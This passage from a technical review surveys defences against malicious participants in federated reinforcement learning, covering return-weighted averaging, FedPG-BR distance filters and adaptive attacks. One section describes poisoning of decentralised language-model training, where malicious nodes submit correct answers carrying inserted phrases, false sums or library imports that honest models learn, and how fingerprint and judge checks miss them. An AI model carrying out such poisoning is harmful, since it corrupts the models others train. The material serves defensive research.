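in the joint average. If four policies earn 500, 500, 500 and 100, the sum is 1,600. The three good policies get 31.25% each and the bad one gets 6.25%, down from 25% in a plain average. The reduction is much smaller when the bad policy is only slightly bad. If it earned 450, it would keep 23%.

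Returns of 200, 180, 190 and −100 add up to 470, so the last policy gets a weight of −100/470, or −21%. The server then subtracts the bad policy, and the weights of the other three add up to 121%. Suppose each policy has a single parameter, which is 1 for the three good policies and −12 for the bad one. The joint policy's parameter is then 1.21 × 1 + 0.21 × 12, or about 3.8, far above the 1 that each honest agent sent.

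The problem gets worse as the bad policy's return falls. At −570, the sum of the returns is zero and the weights are undefined. At −600, the sum is −30, so the bad policy gets a weight of +20 and the good ones get about −6 each. If all the returns are negative, the worst policy gets the largest weight even when they are less extreme. For example, with returns of −100, −100, −100 and −400, the last policy gets 57% of the weight.

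Shifting the returns so that none is negative fixes the signs, but the weights then depend on the size of the shift.

| Average return | 200 | 180 | 190 | −100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight without a shift | 42.6% | 38.3% | 40.4% | −21.3% |
| After subtracting the lowest return | 34.5% | 32.2% | 33.3% | 0% |
| After adding 200 | 31.5% | 29.9% | 30.7% | 7.9% |
| After adding 1,000 | 26.8% | 26.4% | 26.6% | 20.1% |

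Subtracting the lowest return always gives at least one policy a weight of zero, although it looks like the best option here. If four honest policies earned 500, 498, 495 and 490, the last would get no weight despite earning only 2% less than the first. A large constant has the opposite problem because it brings the weights back towards a plain average.

Ma and colleagues tested the defence on a group of two agents with the basic learning method, a small attack budget and 10 test episodes per policy. The defence often protected training, but returns stayed well below those of clean training. The running robot, Half Cheetah, remained vulnerable, which they attribute to the complexity of the task. Negative returns could be another reason, because Half Cheetah's reward is forward speed minus a penalty for effort, so an untrained robot that thrashes without moving forward scores below zero.

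The two-agent test illustrates an advantage over methods that look for outliers. With one honest and one bad agent, there is no majority to compare with, but the server can still measure which policy earns more. However, the test leaves out PPO, where the attack was strongest. With PPO, the agents also send critics, and the defence would weight each critic by the score of its accompanying policy, which is weak evidence of whether the critic is sound.

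### What testing costs and what it misses

Running ten test episodes for each of four agents over 200 rounds takes 8,000 episodes. If each local training step uses one episode, the tests add a fifth to the number of episodes run in training, and the server has to run all the extra ones. Ten episodes may also be too few. If a policy's return has a standard deviation of 100 across episodes, the average of ten episodes has a standard error of 32, and two equally good policies would differ by more than 45 in about a third of tests. Using 100 episodes reduces the standard error to 10, but the server would then run twice as many episodes as the agents.

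ComA-FedRL spreads this work across the agents, which reduces the server's computation but also lets adversaries act as evaluators. An adversary doesn't know whose policy it has received, so it gives every policy a low score. A single adversary runs about one in 11 of an honest policy's tests when there are 12 agents, and one in three when there are four. If the policy earns 1 in other environments and the adversary reports −1, the policy's average drops to 0.82 with 12 agents and 0.33 with four. Anwar and Raychowdhury tested only this mild lie. A report of −20 would lower the averages to −0.9 and −6, and the server might suspect every honest agent. Using the median instead of the average would solve most of this problem, as long as adversaries run fewer than half of each policy's tests.

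Peer testing also gives the adversary information, because cross-evaluation sends it one honest agent's policy at every test. Without access to individual agents' parameters, the AdAMInG attack has to estimate what the honest agents have learned.

A server that tests the policies itself avoids false reports from evaluators, but it needs its own copy of the environment, much as some defences in ordinary federated learning need trusted reference data. Providing that copy is realistic for a simulated robot but much less so for a hospital.

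Both methods can also penalise honest agents with unusual environments. For example, a maze agent may never meet some combinations of neighbouring cells in its own maze, so its policy learns nothing about them and may fail in a maze full of them. Its low score shows that the policy doesn't transfer, which is a reason to give it less influence over other agents but isn't evidence of malice. The joint policy will then learn little from the unusual agent's environment. The defence of Ma and colleagues assumes that all agents share one task, so it would have the same problem whenever the server's test environment differs from an agent's own.

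Some policies behave well only when tested. A backdoor whose trigger occurs in 1% of episodes has a 90% chance of staying hidden in a ten-episode test, and a trigger that never occurs in the test environment stays hidden however long the test is. ComA-FedRL begins with a long phase in which policies are tested but never mixed, so an adversary could send good policies until mixing starts. The published algorithm averages all of an agent's returns, old and new, so bad returns would take a long time to outweigh 75 good scores from the maze task's first phase. Ma and colleagues avoid this by testing every policy in the same round the server uses it.

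Even if each policy earns good returns when tested separately, thoroughly and honestly, their average, which the server deploys, may perform badly. For example, two drones may both fly well, one passing obstacles on the left and the other on the right, but a drone that uses the average of their parameters may fly straight into an obstacle.

### Checking submitted text in language-model training

The same problem arises in decentralised reinforcement learning of language models, where contributors often submit generated text instead of gradients or policies. The model answers a prompt, such as a maths problem, several times, and a program gives each answer a reward, usually 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The popular method GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) then makes every token, or word fragment, of an answer with an above-average reward more likely. The trainer needs to know whether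 a submitted answer came from the current model, and whether it contains something harmful despite earning a good reward.

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes training a 32-billion-parameter model on answers generated by contributors' computers, which anyone could connect. Trusted machines did the training and the checking. A formula assigned prompts based on each worker's address, the training step and the worker's number of earlier submissions, so workers could not pick easy ones. Each answer had to reach the maximum length or end with a stop token that the model gave a probability above 0.1, which made it harder to save computing time by stopping early. Validators checked a random sample of submissions, usually within a minute. If a file failed, the system penalised the worker and removed it from the pool, a kind of final verdict that ComA-FedRL avoids.

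Random checks deter workers who cheat repeatedly. If validators check 10% of files, a worker that submits 20 bad ones has only a 12% chance of escaping. But most of those files may enter the training before the worker is caught, so random checks protect less well against someone who wants to poison the model and doesn't mind being expelled. The listed checks can also miss some false reports, because they require a reported reward to lie within set bounds, and a worker that reports a reward of 1 for a wrong answer would pass that check.

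*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) introduces the main check on where an answer came from, a fingerprint of the model's internal activity. While generating text, the worker records the largest values in the model's last layer and compresses them to 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. The validator runs the finished text through the correct model in a single pass, which is much faster than generating it, and compares the values. Small differences are normal because graphics processors round numbers differently, but this affects the largest values least.

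Ong and colleagues report that the fingerprint caught every change of model, prompt or numerical precision in their tests, with no false alarms. However, they chose the alarm thresholds after analysing the errors of honest runs in the same experiments, which partly explains the absence of false alarms. A worker can still write text with a cheaper model and then run it through the correct one to get a valid fingerprint. Jaghouar and colleagues therefore also check whether the correct model would have given the tokens plausible probabilities.

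More recent systems use variations on these checks. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes a fingerprint of 4 bytes per token, intended to rule out answers from outdated or modified copies of the model. In *Gumbel Substitution* (2026), the trainer checks the tokens themselves by working out which token it would have picked at each position where the choice was uncertain. It accepts an answer only if at least 90% of its picks match the worker's and a few other conditions hold, though the thresholds are provisional. The system pays contributors only for matching tokens, so a worker with slightly outdated weights earns a bit less instead of being expelled.

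All these checks concern where the text came from. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) studied what happens when the text itself is malicious. Each group had four nodes, one of them malicious, and each node trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The malicious node submitted answers that earned full reward but contained something unwanted, such as an irrelevant phrase in the reasoning, a false sum, an import of the attacker's software library or needless length. Because GRPO rewards the whole answer, the honest models learned the unwanted part along with the solution. After about 40 training iterations, nearly all of their answers contained the phrase. The false sum appeared in about 90% of answers and the library import in more than 50%, and answers more than doubled in length.

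Testing returns would not have caught these submissions, because the malicious answers were correct. Blagoev and colleagues also reject filtering out unusual rewards, because early in training the model needs to learn from rare correct answers. They tried two other defences.

The defense that takes less compute applies when all nodes have the same model. Each node checks that every token in a submitted answer is among the 50 that its own model considers most likely at that point. This stopped the phrase and the library import. It failed on the false sum, probably because a wrong digit is still among the 50 most likely tokens. It also failed on the long answers, which the attacker had generated with the same model.

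In the second defence, a separate language model with 14 billion parameters judges each answer, and rejected answers get a reward of zero. This also stopped the phrase and the import, but not the long answers. The honest models learned the false sum at first and unlearned it after about 50 iterations. Blagoev and colleagues also measured how many answers various judges accepted, using reference solutions from the maths dataset as the honest answers.

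| Share of answers accepted | 14B judge, with written reasoning | 14B judge, verdict only | 7B judge, with reasoning | 32B judge, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, false sum | 1.5% | 19.4% | 7.4% | 1.2% |
| Malicious, inserted phrase | 3.8% | 86% | 38% | 37% |
| Honest | 74.8% | 95% | 83.2% | 96% |

The 14B judge with written reasoning caught more than 96% of the malicious answers, but it also rejected a quarter of the honest ones. Adding reasoning increased wrong rejections fivefold, although Blagoev and colleagues call the increase slight. If a quarter of submissions contain the inserted phrase, about 44% of the rejected answers would be honest. If only 1% do, the figure is 96%. These mistakes also affect training, since giving a correct answer zero reward teaches the model to avoid it. Using a larger judge isn't a simple solution, because the 32B model accepted almost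 all honest answers but missed more than a third of those with the phrase.

Blagoev and colleagues tried having each model judge the answers it received, which would remove the need for a separate judge. The models ended up accepting every answer. Training rewarded them for correct answers but gave them no feedback on whether their rejections were right.

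## Filtering gradients that lie too far from the rest

Testing a policy takes extra episodes and a suitable environment. A server that receives one gradient per agent can avoid both by comparing the gradients with each other. Honest agents that run the same policy in identical environments all estimate the same vector, so an update far from most of the others is suspicious. The threshold for suspicion depends on how noisy honest updates are. Fan and colleagues used this idea in FedPG-BR (federated policy gradient with Byzantine resilience), for which they provide a convergence proof and experiments with faulty agents.

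### The two distance rules in FedPG-BR

The proof starts by assuming a limit on the noise. For every policy and every trajectory $\tau$ that the policy can produce,

$$\lVert g(\tau\mid\theta)-\nabla J(\theta)\rVert\le\sigma .$$

This is stricter than a limit on the variance, which would allow rare large deviations. An honest update is an average of $B$ such gradients, so it also lies within $\sigma$ of the true gradient. Two honest updates can therefore be at most $2\sigma$ apart, which happens when they are each $\sigma$ from the true gradient in opposite directions.

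Rule R2 follows from this directly.

1. The server looks for candidates, meaning updates that have more than half of all updates (themselves included) within $2\sigma$.
2. It averages the candidates and picks the one closest to that average as the central vector.
3. It keeps every update within $2\sigma$ of the central vector, discards the others and averages what is left.

Every candidate lies within $3\sigma$ of the true gradient. Fewer than half of the agents are bad, so each candidate has at least one honest close neighbour. That neighbour is within $\sigma$ of the true gradient, and the candidate is within $2\sigma$ of the neighbour.

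Rule R1 uses the same three steps with a tighter threshold. When an agent averages $B$ trajectories, much of the noise cancels. A standard concentration inequality shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, all honest updates lie within $\sigma\sqrt{V/B}$ of the true gradient, where $V=2\log(2K/\delta)$. The number of agents $K$ appears in the logarithm because the bound has to hold for all of them at once. Two honest updates are then at most

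$$2\sigma\sqrt{V/B}$$

apart, and this is R1's threshold. The server tries R1 first. If fewer than $(1-\alpha)K$ updates survive, R1 must have dropped an honest agent, so the server starts again with R2.

With $K=10$, $B=64$ and $\delta=0.0003$, for example, $V$ is about 22.2 and the threshold is about $1.18\sigma$, compared with $2\sigma$ under R2.

The convergence theorem requires $\delta\le 1/(5KB)$ and $2K/\delta\le e^{B/2}$. The second condition is equivalent to $V\le B$, so R1 is never looser than R2. Inserting the largest permitted $\delta$ gives $10K^2B\le e^{B/2}$. With ten agents, the smallest batch that satisfies this is 20 episodes (20,000 against 22,026), since 19 episodes give 19,000 against 13,360. With 100 agents, the minimum is 30. At 20 episodes, R1's threshold is still $1.99\sigma$, so R1 adds little to R2 until the batch is much larger. A further condition on how smoothly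 the policy responds to its parameters may raise the minimum.

After filtering, the server has an average $\mu$ and takes several steps with it, about four per round in the CartPole experiment. At each step, the server plays $b$ fresh episodes of its own and uses

$$v_n=\frac1b\sum_{j=1}^{b}\Big[g(\tau_j\mid\theta_n)-\omega_j\,g(\tau_j\mid\theta_0)\Big]+\mu .$$

The bracket corrects $\mu$ for how much the gradient has changed since the start of the round, when the parameters were $\theta_0$. The weight $\omega_j$ is needed because the fresh episodes come from the newer policy $\theta_n$. Reusing $\mu$ saves the agents many episodes, but it doesn't correct the filter's mistakes, since any error in $\mu$ enters all of these steps.

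### A gap in the 3σ argument

Fan and colleagues claim that R2 never discards an honest update, and that any bad update it accepts lies within $3\sigma$ of the true gradient. Both claims depend on the central vector lying within $\sigma$ of the true gradient. If it does, an honest update is at most $2\sigma$ from the central vector, and an accepted bad update is at most $2\sigma+\sigma=3\sigma$ from the true gradient.

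The argument that the central vector is that close covers a single arrangement, in which all honest agents send the same vector at distance $\sigma$ from the truth and all bad agents send the same vector at distance $3\sigma$. The average then lies at $(1+2\alpha)\sigma$, less than $2\sigma$, so the nearest candidate is honest.

The claim fails for other arrangements. Suppose the updates are single numbers and the true gradient is 0. Six honest agents send $\sigma$, a seventh sends $-\sigma$, and three bad agents send $3\sigma$, $3\sigma$ and $1.4\sigma$. All ten updates qualify as candidates, and their average is $1.24\sigma$. The candidate closest to that average is the bad agent's $1.4\sigma$, so the server keeps everything between $-0.6\sigma$ and $3.4\sigma$, which includes all three bad updates but excludes an honest one. If seven honest agents send $\sigma$ and the bad ones send $1.5\sigma$,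 $3\sigma$ and $3.5\sigma$, the server accepts even the update at $3.5\sigma$. R1 has the same weakness at smaller distances.

A bound of $5\sigma$ does hold in every case, because the central vector is itself a candidate and so lies within $3\sigma$ of the truth. The supervised-learning filter that Fan and colleagues adapted was more cautious, keeping updates within $4\sigma$ of the centre even though a bad one might then be $7\sigma$ from the truth. Going back to those values would probably restore the convergence result with larger constants. The gap matters more for detection. If honest updates always passed, a single rejection would prove that an agent was bad, but with the published threshold it doesn't.

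### What the theorem promises

The theorem bounds the expected squared length of the true gradient at the policy that training returns. The bound has three parts. The first shrinks as training continues. The second is proportional to $\sigma^2/(KB)$ and comes from noise in the honest agents' gradients. The third is proportional to $\alpha^2\sigma^2V/B$ and comes from bad updates that pass the filter. When the gradient is near zero, small changes to the policy barely improve it, but the policy may still be mediocre.

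To bring the squared gradient below $\epsilon$, each agent needs a number of episodes of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\epsilon^{5/3}K^{2/3}}+\frac{\alpha^{4/3}}{\epsilon^{5/3}} .$$

The first term is the number of episodes each agent would need if there were no bad agents, and it falls as more agents join. The second is the number of extra episodes needed because of bad agents. It depends on their share of the group, so adding agents doesn't reduce it if the share stays the same. Ignoring constants, each agent in a group of ten honest agents needs 22% of the episodes that a lone agent would. If three of the ten are bad, the figure is 42%, and with 30% bad agents it never falls below 20% however large the group. The two terms are equal when the number of bad agents is $\sqrt K$.

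### Three bad agents out of ten

Fan and colleagues tested the filter on CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart), LunarLander (landing a simulated spacecraft) and HalfCheetah (making a simulated robot run). Three of the ten agents sent random vectors, acted at random, or sent the gradient multiplied by −2.5. The researchers repeated each experiment ten times and measured the joint policy's return over ten test episodes in each iteration.

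With FedPG-BR, the group with three bad agents clearly outperformed a single agent in all three tasks. On HalfCheetah it did about as well as ten honest agents. The two unprotected federated methods did worse than a single agent on CartPole and LunarLander too. On those two tasks, both the reversed gradients and the random actions stopped them from learning.

The one-step task from the first section suggests why agents that act at random do so much damage, even though they compute their gradients with the correct formula. Action A gives a reward of 11 and action B gives 10. If the policy has already learned to pick A 90% of the time, the true gradient is 0.09. An agent that picks A only half the time, but computes its gradient as if it had followed the policy, sends −3.95 on average without a baseline, because it takes B far more often than the policy would and each B contributes −9. Three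 such agents among ten bring the mean to −1.12 and push the policy back towards random behaviour. At the start of training, when the policy itself picks each action half the time, these agents are indistinguishable from honest ones and do no harm. If every agent subtracted the policy's average return of 10.9 as a baseline, the random agents would send +0.41 on average, which is the right direction.

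The experiments report returns, not how often the filter caught the bad agents. Fan and colleagues conclude that it removed them effectively, and the comparison with SVRPG supports this indirectly. SVRPG, an unprotected method, also plays episodes at the server and applies a similar correction, so the filter is the most likely reason for the difference. But the returns can't show whether the filter caught a bad agent in 95% of rounds or in 60%, or how many honest updates it discarded. Matching ten honest agents is also an imprecise test, because a perfect filter would leave seven honest agents, which by the theorem's formula need only 27% more episodes each than ten would. The experiments also didn't compare the filter with a median or a trimmed mean, so it remains unclear whether singling out individual agents improved on robust averaging.

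The experiments' settings also fall outside the theorem. Fan and colleagues used $\delta=0.6$ in all three tasks, but the theorem allows at most about 0.0004 for HalfCheetah. At 0.6, the proof guarantees only a 40% chance that all honest updates are as close together as R1 assumes. CartPole used batches of 12 to 20 episodes, mostly below the minimum. A large $\delta$ also makes the filter stricter. With HalfCheetah's batches of about 48 episodes, the threshold was roughly $0.76\sigma$, but the theorem requires at least $1.34\sigma$. This may well be a sensible practical choice, but the experiments tested a tuned filter rather than the one in the proof.

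### When the assumptions fail

$\sigma$ is the hardest quantity to obtain. It is a maximum over all trajectories and all policies, so a sample can only give a lower bound. Fan and colleagues say that the server can estimate it, and they used 0.06 for CartPole, 0.07 for LunarLander and 0.9 for HalfCheetah. The known upper bound on a gradient's length is too large to be useful. For CartPole, with 500 steps per episode, a reward of 1 per step, a discount factor of 0.999 and no baseline, it is 500,000 times the largest gradient of a single action's log-probability. Unless the code rescales the returns, a $\sigma$ that is certain to hold would be millions of times larger than the 0.06 used in the experiment, and the filter would accept almost any gradient.

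Even with a correct $\sigma$, the filter can accept harmful gradients. In the one-step task with both actions equally likely and no baseline, the true gradient is 0.25 and $\sigma$ is exactly 5.25 at that policy. With ten agents and 64 episodes each, R1's threshold is about 6.2. An agent that multiplies its gradient by −2.5 sends −0.625 on average, which is only 0.875 from the honest average, so the filter almost always keeps it. With three such agents, the mean of all ten is about −0.01 and learning stalls. This is consistent with the theorem, whose error term is far larger than the gradient here. Each agent would need about 4,400 episodes per round to reduce R1's threshold to 0.875. With the noise-free baseline of 10.5, the filter would catch the reversed gradients immediately. The quality of the baseline can therefore affect how well a distance filter works more than the filter's own rules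 do.

The filter also requires honest agents to have similar true gradients. Suppose one hospital's true gradient differs from the others by $0.4\sigma$ because its patients are older. At 64 episodes per round, its updates pass easily. At 1,000 episodes, R1's threshold falls to about $0.33\sigma$, and the server discards the hospital's updates in almost every round. More data reduces noise but not real differences between agents, so tightening the threshold as data grows helps the filter catch bad agents but also makes it exclude unusual honest ones more reliably.

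More than half of the agents must be honest, and the server needs an estimate of $\alpha$, the fraction of bad agents, to decide when R1 has failed. In the experiments, the server had the exact value, 0.3. If the estimate is 0.1 when three of ten agents are bad, R1 may correctly keep seven updates, but this is fewer than the nine implied by the estimate, so the server switches to the looser R2. If the estimate is 0.3 when no agents are bad, R1 can discard three honest agents' updates without triggering the fallback.

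The filter can protect training only because each agent acts in its own copy of the environment. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks*, point out that in a shared environment a bad agent does its damage through its actions, which message screening cannot undo. Their method learns to perform well against the worst actions the hidden agents could take, without identifying those agents.

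### Later methods that assume less

Later work replaces the hard limit on every trajectory with a limit on the variance, $\mathbb E\lVert g-\nabla J\rVert^2\le\sigma^2$, which is the usual assumption for policy gradients without bad agents. The server then no longer needs a distance threshold based on $\sigma$.

Jordan, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Decentralized Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Fault-Tolerance and Provably Fast Convergence*, do this in a server-based method called ByzPG. In most rounds, the server updates the policy using a small batch of its own episodes and a correction to the previous gradient. Occasionally, at random, it collects large-batch gradients from all agents and combines them with a robust rule. If the large batch has 64 episodes, this happens in about one round in 64. They do not use the agents in the small-batch rounds because their analysis suggests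 that the bias from robust aggregation would outweigh the reduction in noise.

To bring the length of the gradient below $\epsilon$, each agent needs episodes of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\epsilon^{3}}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{K}}+\frac1K\right).$$

Bad agents now add fewer episodes per agent as the group grows, even if their share stays the same. With ten agents, three of them bad, each needs 27% of the episodes a lone agent needs, again ignoring constants. With 1,000 agents and the same share of bad ones, each needs less than 2%. These figures leave out the server's own episodes, and the method still assumes identical environments.

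Relying on the server's episodes is one of the objections that Ganesh, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Global Convergence Guarantees for Federated Policy Gradient Methods with Adversaries*, raise against FedPG-BR, because federated learning generally rules this out to avoid data leaks and privacy problems. They also object that FedPG-BR needs a bound on the variance of the weights $\omega_j$, which nobody can verify in practice, and that its proof leads only to a stationary point. In their method, Res-NHARPG, the server just combines the agents' vectors with a robust rule $F$ and takes a step of fixed length in the resulting direction. The rule has to satisfy

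$$\lVert F(u_1,\dots,u_K)-\bar u_{\text{honest}}\rVert\le\lambda\max_{i,j\ \text{honest}}\lVert u_i-u_j\rVert .$$

In words, the result may differ from the honest average by at most $\lambda$ times the largest distance between two honest updates. The final return then comes within $\epsilon$ of the best possible one, apart from an error that depends on what the network can represent, after a number of episodes per agent that grows as

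$$\frac{1}{\epsilon^2}\left(\frac1K+\lambda^2\log K\right),$$

up to another logarithm. This is a much stronger promise than a stationary point, but it requires every change in the parameters to alter the policy noticeably. Neural networks usually have redundant parameters that violate this condition.

Ganesh and colleagues list $\lambda$ for six rules. Three of them are the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median. Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, picks the update closest to its nearest neighbours. Minimum-diameter averaging searches for the most compact group of $K-f$ updates, where $f$ is the number of bad agents, and averages it. The sixth, MeaMed, averages the values nearest the median in each coordinate. Putting a large neural network into their formulas gives these values:

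| Rule | $\lambda$ with 3 bad agents of 10 | $\lambda$ with 10 bad agents of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum-diameter averaging | 0.86 | 0.22 |
| Geometric median | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Krum | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 3.8 | 10.5 |
| MeaMed | 4.5 | 4.2 |

Ganesh and colleagues call minimum-diameter averaging, the trimmed mean and MeaMed optimal. For the last two, this holds only if the number of parameters is small compared with the number of agents, because their $\lambda$ contains a factor of $\min(\sqrt d,\,2\sqrt{K-f})$ for $d$ parameters. By this formula, the trimmed mean has no advantage over Krum with a large network and 100 agents. Minimum-diameter averaging keeps its advantage but has to search through possible groups of agents. There are 120 ways to choose seven agents from ten, and about 17 trillion ways to choose 90 from 100.

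In experiments with three bad agents out of ten and the same three faults that Fan and colleagues used, all six rules reached the maximum return on CartPole within 1,000 episodes. On the inverted pendulum, only minimum-diameter averaging reached it in every test. Random actions were harder to handle than one might expect from Fan and colleagues' results. Ganesh and colleagues attribute this to the actions' indirect effect on the gradient, which is the only information the rules use.

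These filtering methods do not amount to detection. Minimum-diameter averaging leaves out three agents in every round even if all ten are honest, so exclusion is weak evidence that an agent is malicious or faulty. FedPG-BR can at least keep every agent.

The most recent of these methods gives the clearest account of what limits all of them. Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories*, study Q-learning, in which agents estimate a table of how much return each action in each state will lead to. In most federated methods, agents update their own copies several times between messages, so honest copies drift apart and give bad agents room to hide. Maity and Mitra freeze the shared table instead. Each agent averages all its samples for every entry and sends the averages. The server takes a trimmed mean for each entry and updates the table once. After $T$ steps per agent,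 and ignoring logarithms, the error is of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{pKT}}+\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{pT}},$$

where $p$ is how often agents visit the rarest combination of state and action. Bad agents start to dominate the error when there are more than $\sqrt K$ of them, as in FedPG-BR. Their effect vanishes as honest agents collect more data.

Maity and Mitra also prove that an error of order $\alpha/\sqrt T$ is unavoidable. They construct two tasks with slightly different rewards and have the bad agents send rewards that make the tasks look identical to the server. Any method will then be wrong in at least one task with probability at least a quarter. The result holds even if the server has every raw reward the agents report, so no detector can remove this error by analysing the reports better.

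Maity and Mitra partly relax the requirement that agents be alike by letting them explore different parts of one environment, provided that most agents visiting each part are honest. Their guarantee needs many agents. For a maze with 100 cells and four actions, a million steps per agent and a 5% chance of failure, the theorem requires at least 52. It also applies only to methods that store values in tables, not to neural networks. None of these guarantees covers an actor-critic method, where agents would send a critic along with the policy gradient.

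### Length, direction, spread and change over time

All the rules above compare the positions of updates within one round. A distance combines several properties that a detector could examine separately. Suppose that the true gradient has length 1, that the noise in each honest update typically has length 3, and that three of ten agents reverse their gradients, either keeping their original length or multiplying them by 2.5 as in Fan and colleagues' experiments. The table compares each kind of update with an honest one. The cosine measures direction and is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

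| Update from the three agents | Typical distance from an honest update | Average cosine with an honest update | Progress of the plain mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 4.2 | 0.1 | 100% |
| Reversed | 4.7 | −0.1 | 40% |
| Reversed and multiplied by 2.5 | 8.8 | −0.1 | −5% |

The larger reversed gradient is easy to detect by distance, mainly because multiplying the gradient by −2.5 also enlarges its noise. A plain reversal is only about 10% farther away than an honest update, yet it reduces the group's progress by 60%. Detecting the multiplied version is therefore weak evidence that a distance filter would detect a plain reversal.

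Length alone would reveal the multiplied version too, since these updates are typically 2.5 times as long as honest ones. It could also expose random vectors of the wrong size, or a crashed agent that sends zeros. It would not reveal a plain reversal, and any attacker can rescale its vector to a normal length. Taking steps of fixed length, as Res-NHARPG does, prevents a huge update from producing a huge step, but the update can still determine the step's direction if the server uses a plain mean.

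In principle, direction separates the plain reversal from honest updates, because the reversal flips the sign of the average cosine. In practice, telling 0.1 from −0.1 depends on how the noise is distributed. If it spreads evenly over 5,000 parameters, chance moves the cosine by only about 0.01 and the reversal is obvious. If most of the noise falls along ten directions, chance moves the cosine by about 0.3, which hides the reversal. The second case seems more realistic in reinforcement learning, at least in part, because the return multiplies the whole gradient of an episode and moves many parameters together.

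The spread of an agent's updates could reveal a fault that distance misses. For example, an agent that keeps replaying one stored episode may send a plausible gradient that barely varies from round to round. A server could also ask each agent for separate gradients from two halves of its batch and check that they differ by a normal amount. But the normal spread changes as the policy learns, even when no agent is faulty. In the one-step task without a baseline, the standard deviation of a single episode's gradient falls from 5.25 to 3.03 as the probability of A rises from 50% to 90%.

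Change over time may be the most useful signal for faults, because a bias too small to see in one round can become detectable over many. In the one-step task with 64 episodes per round, the reversed and multiplied gradient differs from an honest one by 0.875 on average, but the standard deviation of that difference is about 1.8, so a single round reveals almost nothing. If the server compared running averages, and the policy changed little over those rounds, the gap would reach three standard errors after about 37 rounds.

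FedPG-BR keeps no such record. Jordan and colleagues argue that remembering past messages is useless, because their model allows different agents to be bad in each iteration. That assumption is a reasonable worst case for a proof, but a broken sensor usually stays broken, and a server that keeps no history loses the easiest evidence of the fault. In supervised federated learning, FLDetector checks whether each participant's updates are consistent over time.

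Ganesh and colleagues instead have each honest agent send a running average of its own past gradients, corrected for changes in the policy. This average becomes less noisy as training proceeds, so the honest updates move closer together. The server still keeps no record of which agent sent which update. A temporary fault would also affect the agent's later messages, because the corrupted gradient would stay in the average and lose weight only slowly.

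Neither FedPG-BR nor the later methods score agents by length, direction, spread or history separately. Fan and colleagues and Ganesh and colleagues judge their methods by returns, so they report no detection rates for these signals. A simple and useful first experiment would record all four signals in the existing fault tests, along with which agents the filter rejects in each round, and repeat the tests with gradients that are reversed but keep their normal length.

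## Experiments with attackers that know the filter

In the fault tests of FedPG-BR, the bad agents behaved the same way whatever rule the server used, but an attacker that knows the rule can adapt to it. Fan and colleagues tested this kind of attack in 2021. Three of the ten agents colluded, knew exactly how the filter works, and stayed near the limit of what it should accept. On CartPole, LunarLander and HalfCheetah, the joint policy did only slightly worse than with ten honest agents, and clearly better than a single agent training alone.

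This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because the same people designed the filter and the attack. Their attackers tried to avoid being filtered out rather than to do as much harm as possible. The attackers also aimed for the 3σ limit in the proof, but the filter can accept gradients farther than that from the true gradient.

### A stronger attack on the same filter

*Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Fang, Wang and Gong, 2025) reports a very different result with 30 agents, nine of them malicious, the same share as in the 2021 test. On CartPole, FedPG-BR earned the maximum return of 500 when all agents were honest and 101.4 under attack. The attack shows that limiting how far each update lies from the others doesn't guarantee that the joint update points in a useful direction.

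In that test, the attacker saw every agent's update, a strong assumption when agents send their updates only to the server. When it knew the aggregation rule but saw only the malicious agents' own updates, the return was 242.6. The attackers in the 2021 test had about the same knowledge, so extra knowledge can't explain most of the difference between the two papers. Fang and colleagues' attacker could learn from nine agents' gradients instead of three, but its different aim seems more important.

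Two older attacks, designed for supervised federated learning, had little effect on FedPG-BR. A filter can therefore withstand a standard set of attacks and still fail against one designed for it. The attack also worked when it started halfway through training, so the damage doesn't depend on disrupting the first rounds.

Rules borrowed from supervised federated learning did no better. With the coordinate-wise median, the return on LunarLander fell from 219.3 to −33.3. On CartPole, the geometric median and the FLAME filter each failed against at least one of the attacks. The trimmed mean failed even against attackers that didn't use knowledge of the filter. When the malicious agents acted at random on the inverted pendulum, the return was 152.7 out of a maximum of 1,000. Ganesh and colleagues also found random actions unexpectedly hard to handle.

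Fang and colleagues added random noise to the rewards to imitate differences between environments, and FedPG-BR's return under attack was then below 100. Such noise is a mild form of heterogeneity. If it is drawn independently at every step, it adds at most about 7 to the standard deviation of a return that can reach 500, and all agents still have the same true gradient. The result is therefore weak evidence about agents in different environments, such as hospitals with different patients.

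These results don't refute the convergence theorem for FedPG-BR, because the settings don't meet its conditions, and neither did those in the original experiments. With 30 agents, the theorem requires batches of at least 25 episodes, but the CartPole runs used 16. Fang and colleagues also computed the gradients without a baseline, which makes honest agents' updates noisier than necessary. Repeating the experiments with larger batches and a good baseline would show how much of the collapse remains.

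### How small deviations add up

A filter that judges each round separately limits the error in each step, but small errors can add up over many steps. In the CartPole runs, each agent played 5,000 episodes in batches of 16, or about 312 rounds. Suppose chance typically shifts the joint update by a distance of 1 in each round, and malicious agents shift it by 0.1, always in the same direction. In a single round, the malicious shift is too small to distinguish from chance. Over 312 rounds, the random shifts partly cancel and add up to about √312, or 18, while the malicious shifts add up to 31.

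Honest agents may correct some of this drift. If the return has a single peak, their gradients point back towards it. But the return of a neural-network policy usually has many local peaks, as Fang and colleagues note, so a drifting policy can end up near a poor one. The honest agents' gradients will then keep it there. These agents also collect new experience with the altered policy, so they may rarely visit the states where a better policy would earn more.

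Accumulation is a plausible explanation for the collapse, but Fang and colleagues did not measure how often the filter accepted the malicious updates or analyze the attack theoretically. Bad mistakes by the filter in a smaller number of rounds could also have caused the large losses.

### Separate policies that vote

Fang and colleagues' defence limits how many policies one malicious agent can reach.

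1. The server divides the agents into separate groups, for example by applying a fixed scrambling function (a hash) to their IDs.
2. Each group trains its own policy, using any aggregation rule.
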